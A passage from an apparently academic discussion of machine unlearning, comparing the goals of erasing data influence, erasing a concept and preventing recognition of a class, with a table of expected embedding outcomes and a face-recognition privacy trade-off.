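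If the forget set contains every truck, untraining and unlearning have the same target, a model that behaves as if trained only on the retained data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines class unlearning the same way. So even Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of erasing a concept doesn't justify reducing recovery below the retrained model's level. Justifying that requires the further aim of preventing anyone from recognising the class.

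| Aim | What the operator deletes | Correct outcome for the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the data's influence | Some trucks | Deleted trucks stay where unseen trucks would fall, usually in the truck cluster |
| Erase the data's influence | Every truck | Trucks move to where a model trained without them would put them, mostly near automobiles, and may still be partly separable |
| Erase the concept, using retraining as the reference | Some or all trucks | All trucks, including any not in the forget set, move to those same places |
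| Prevent recognition | A whole class or identity | No recoverable cluster remains, whether the method scatters the images or mixes them into other classes |

For a person leaving a face recognition system, the second and fourth rows conflict. Retraining removes the influence of their photographs but may leave the person easy to recognise. Scattering makes them harder to recognise but risks harming the system's performance on other people. This extra protection is most useful when an attacker has only the embeddings that a service releases. An attacker with the model's weights and several photographs of the person, as in the five-image attack, could often recognise them with a different model instead.
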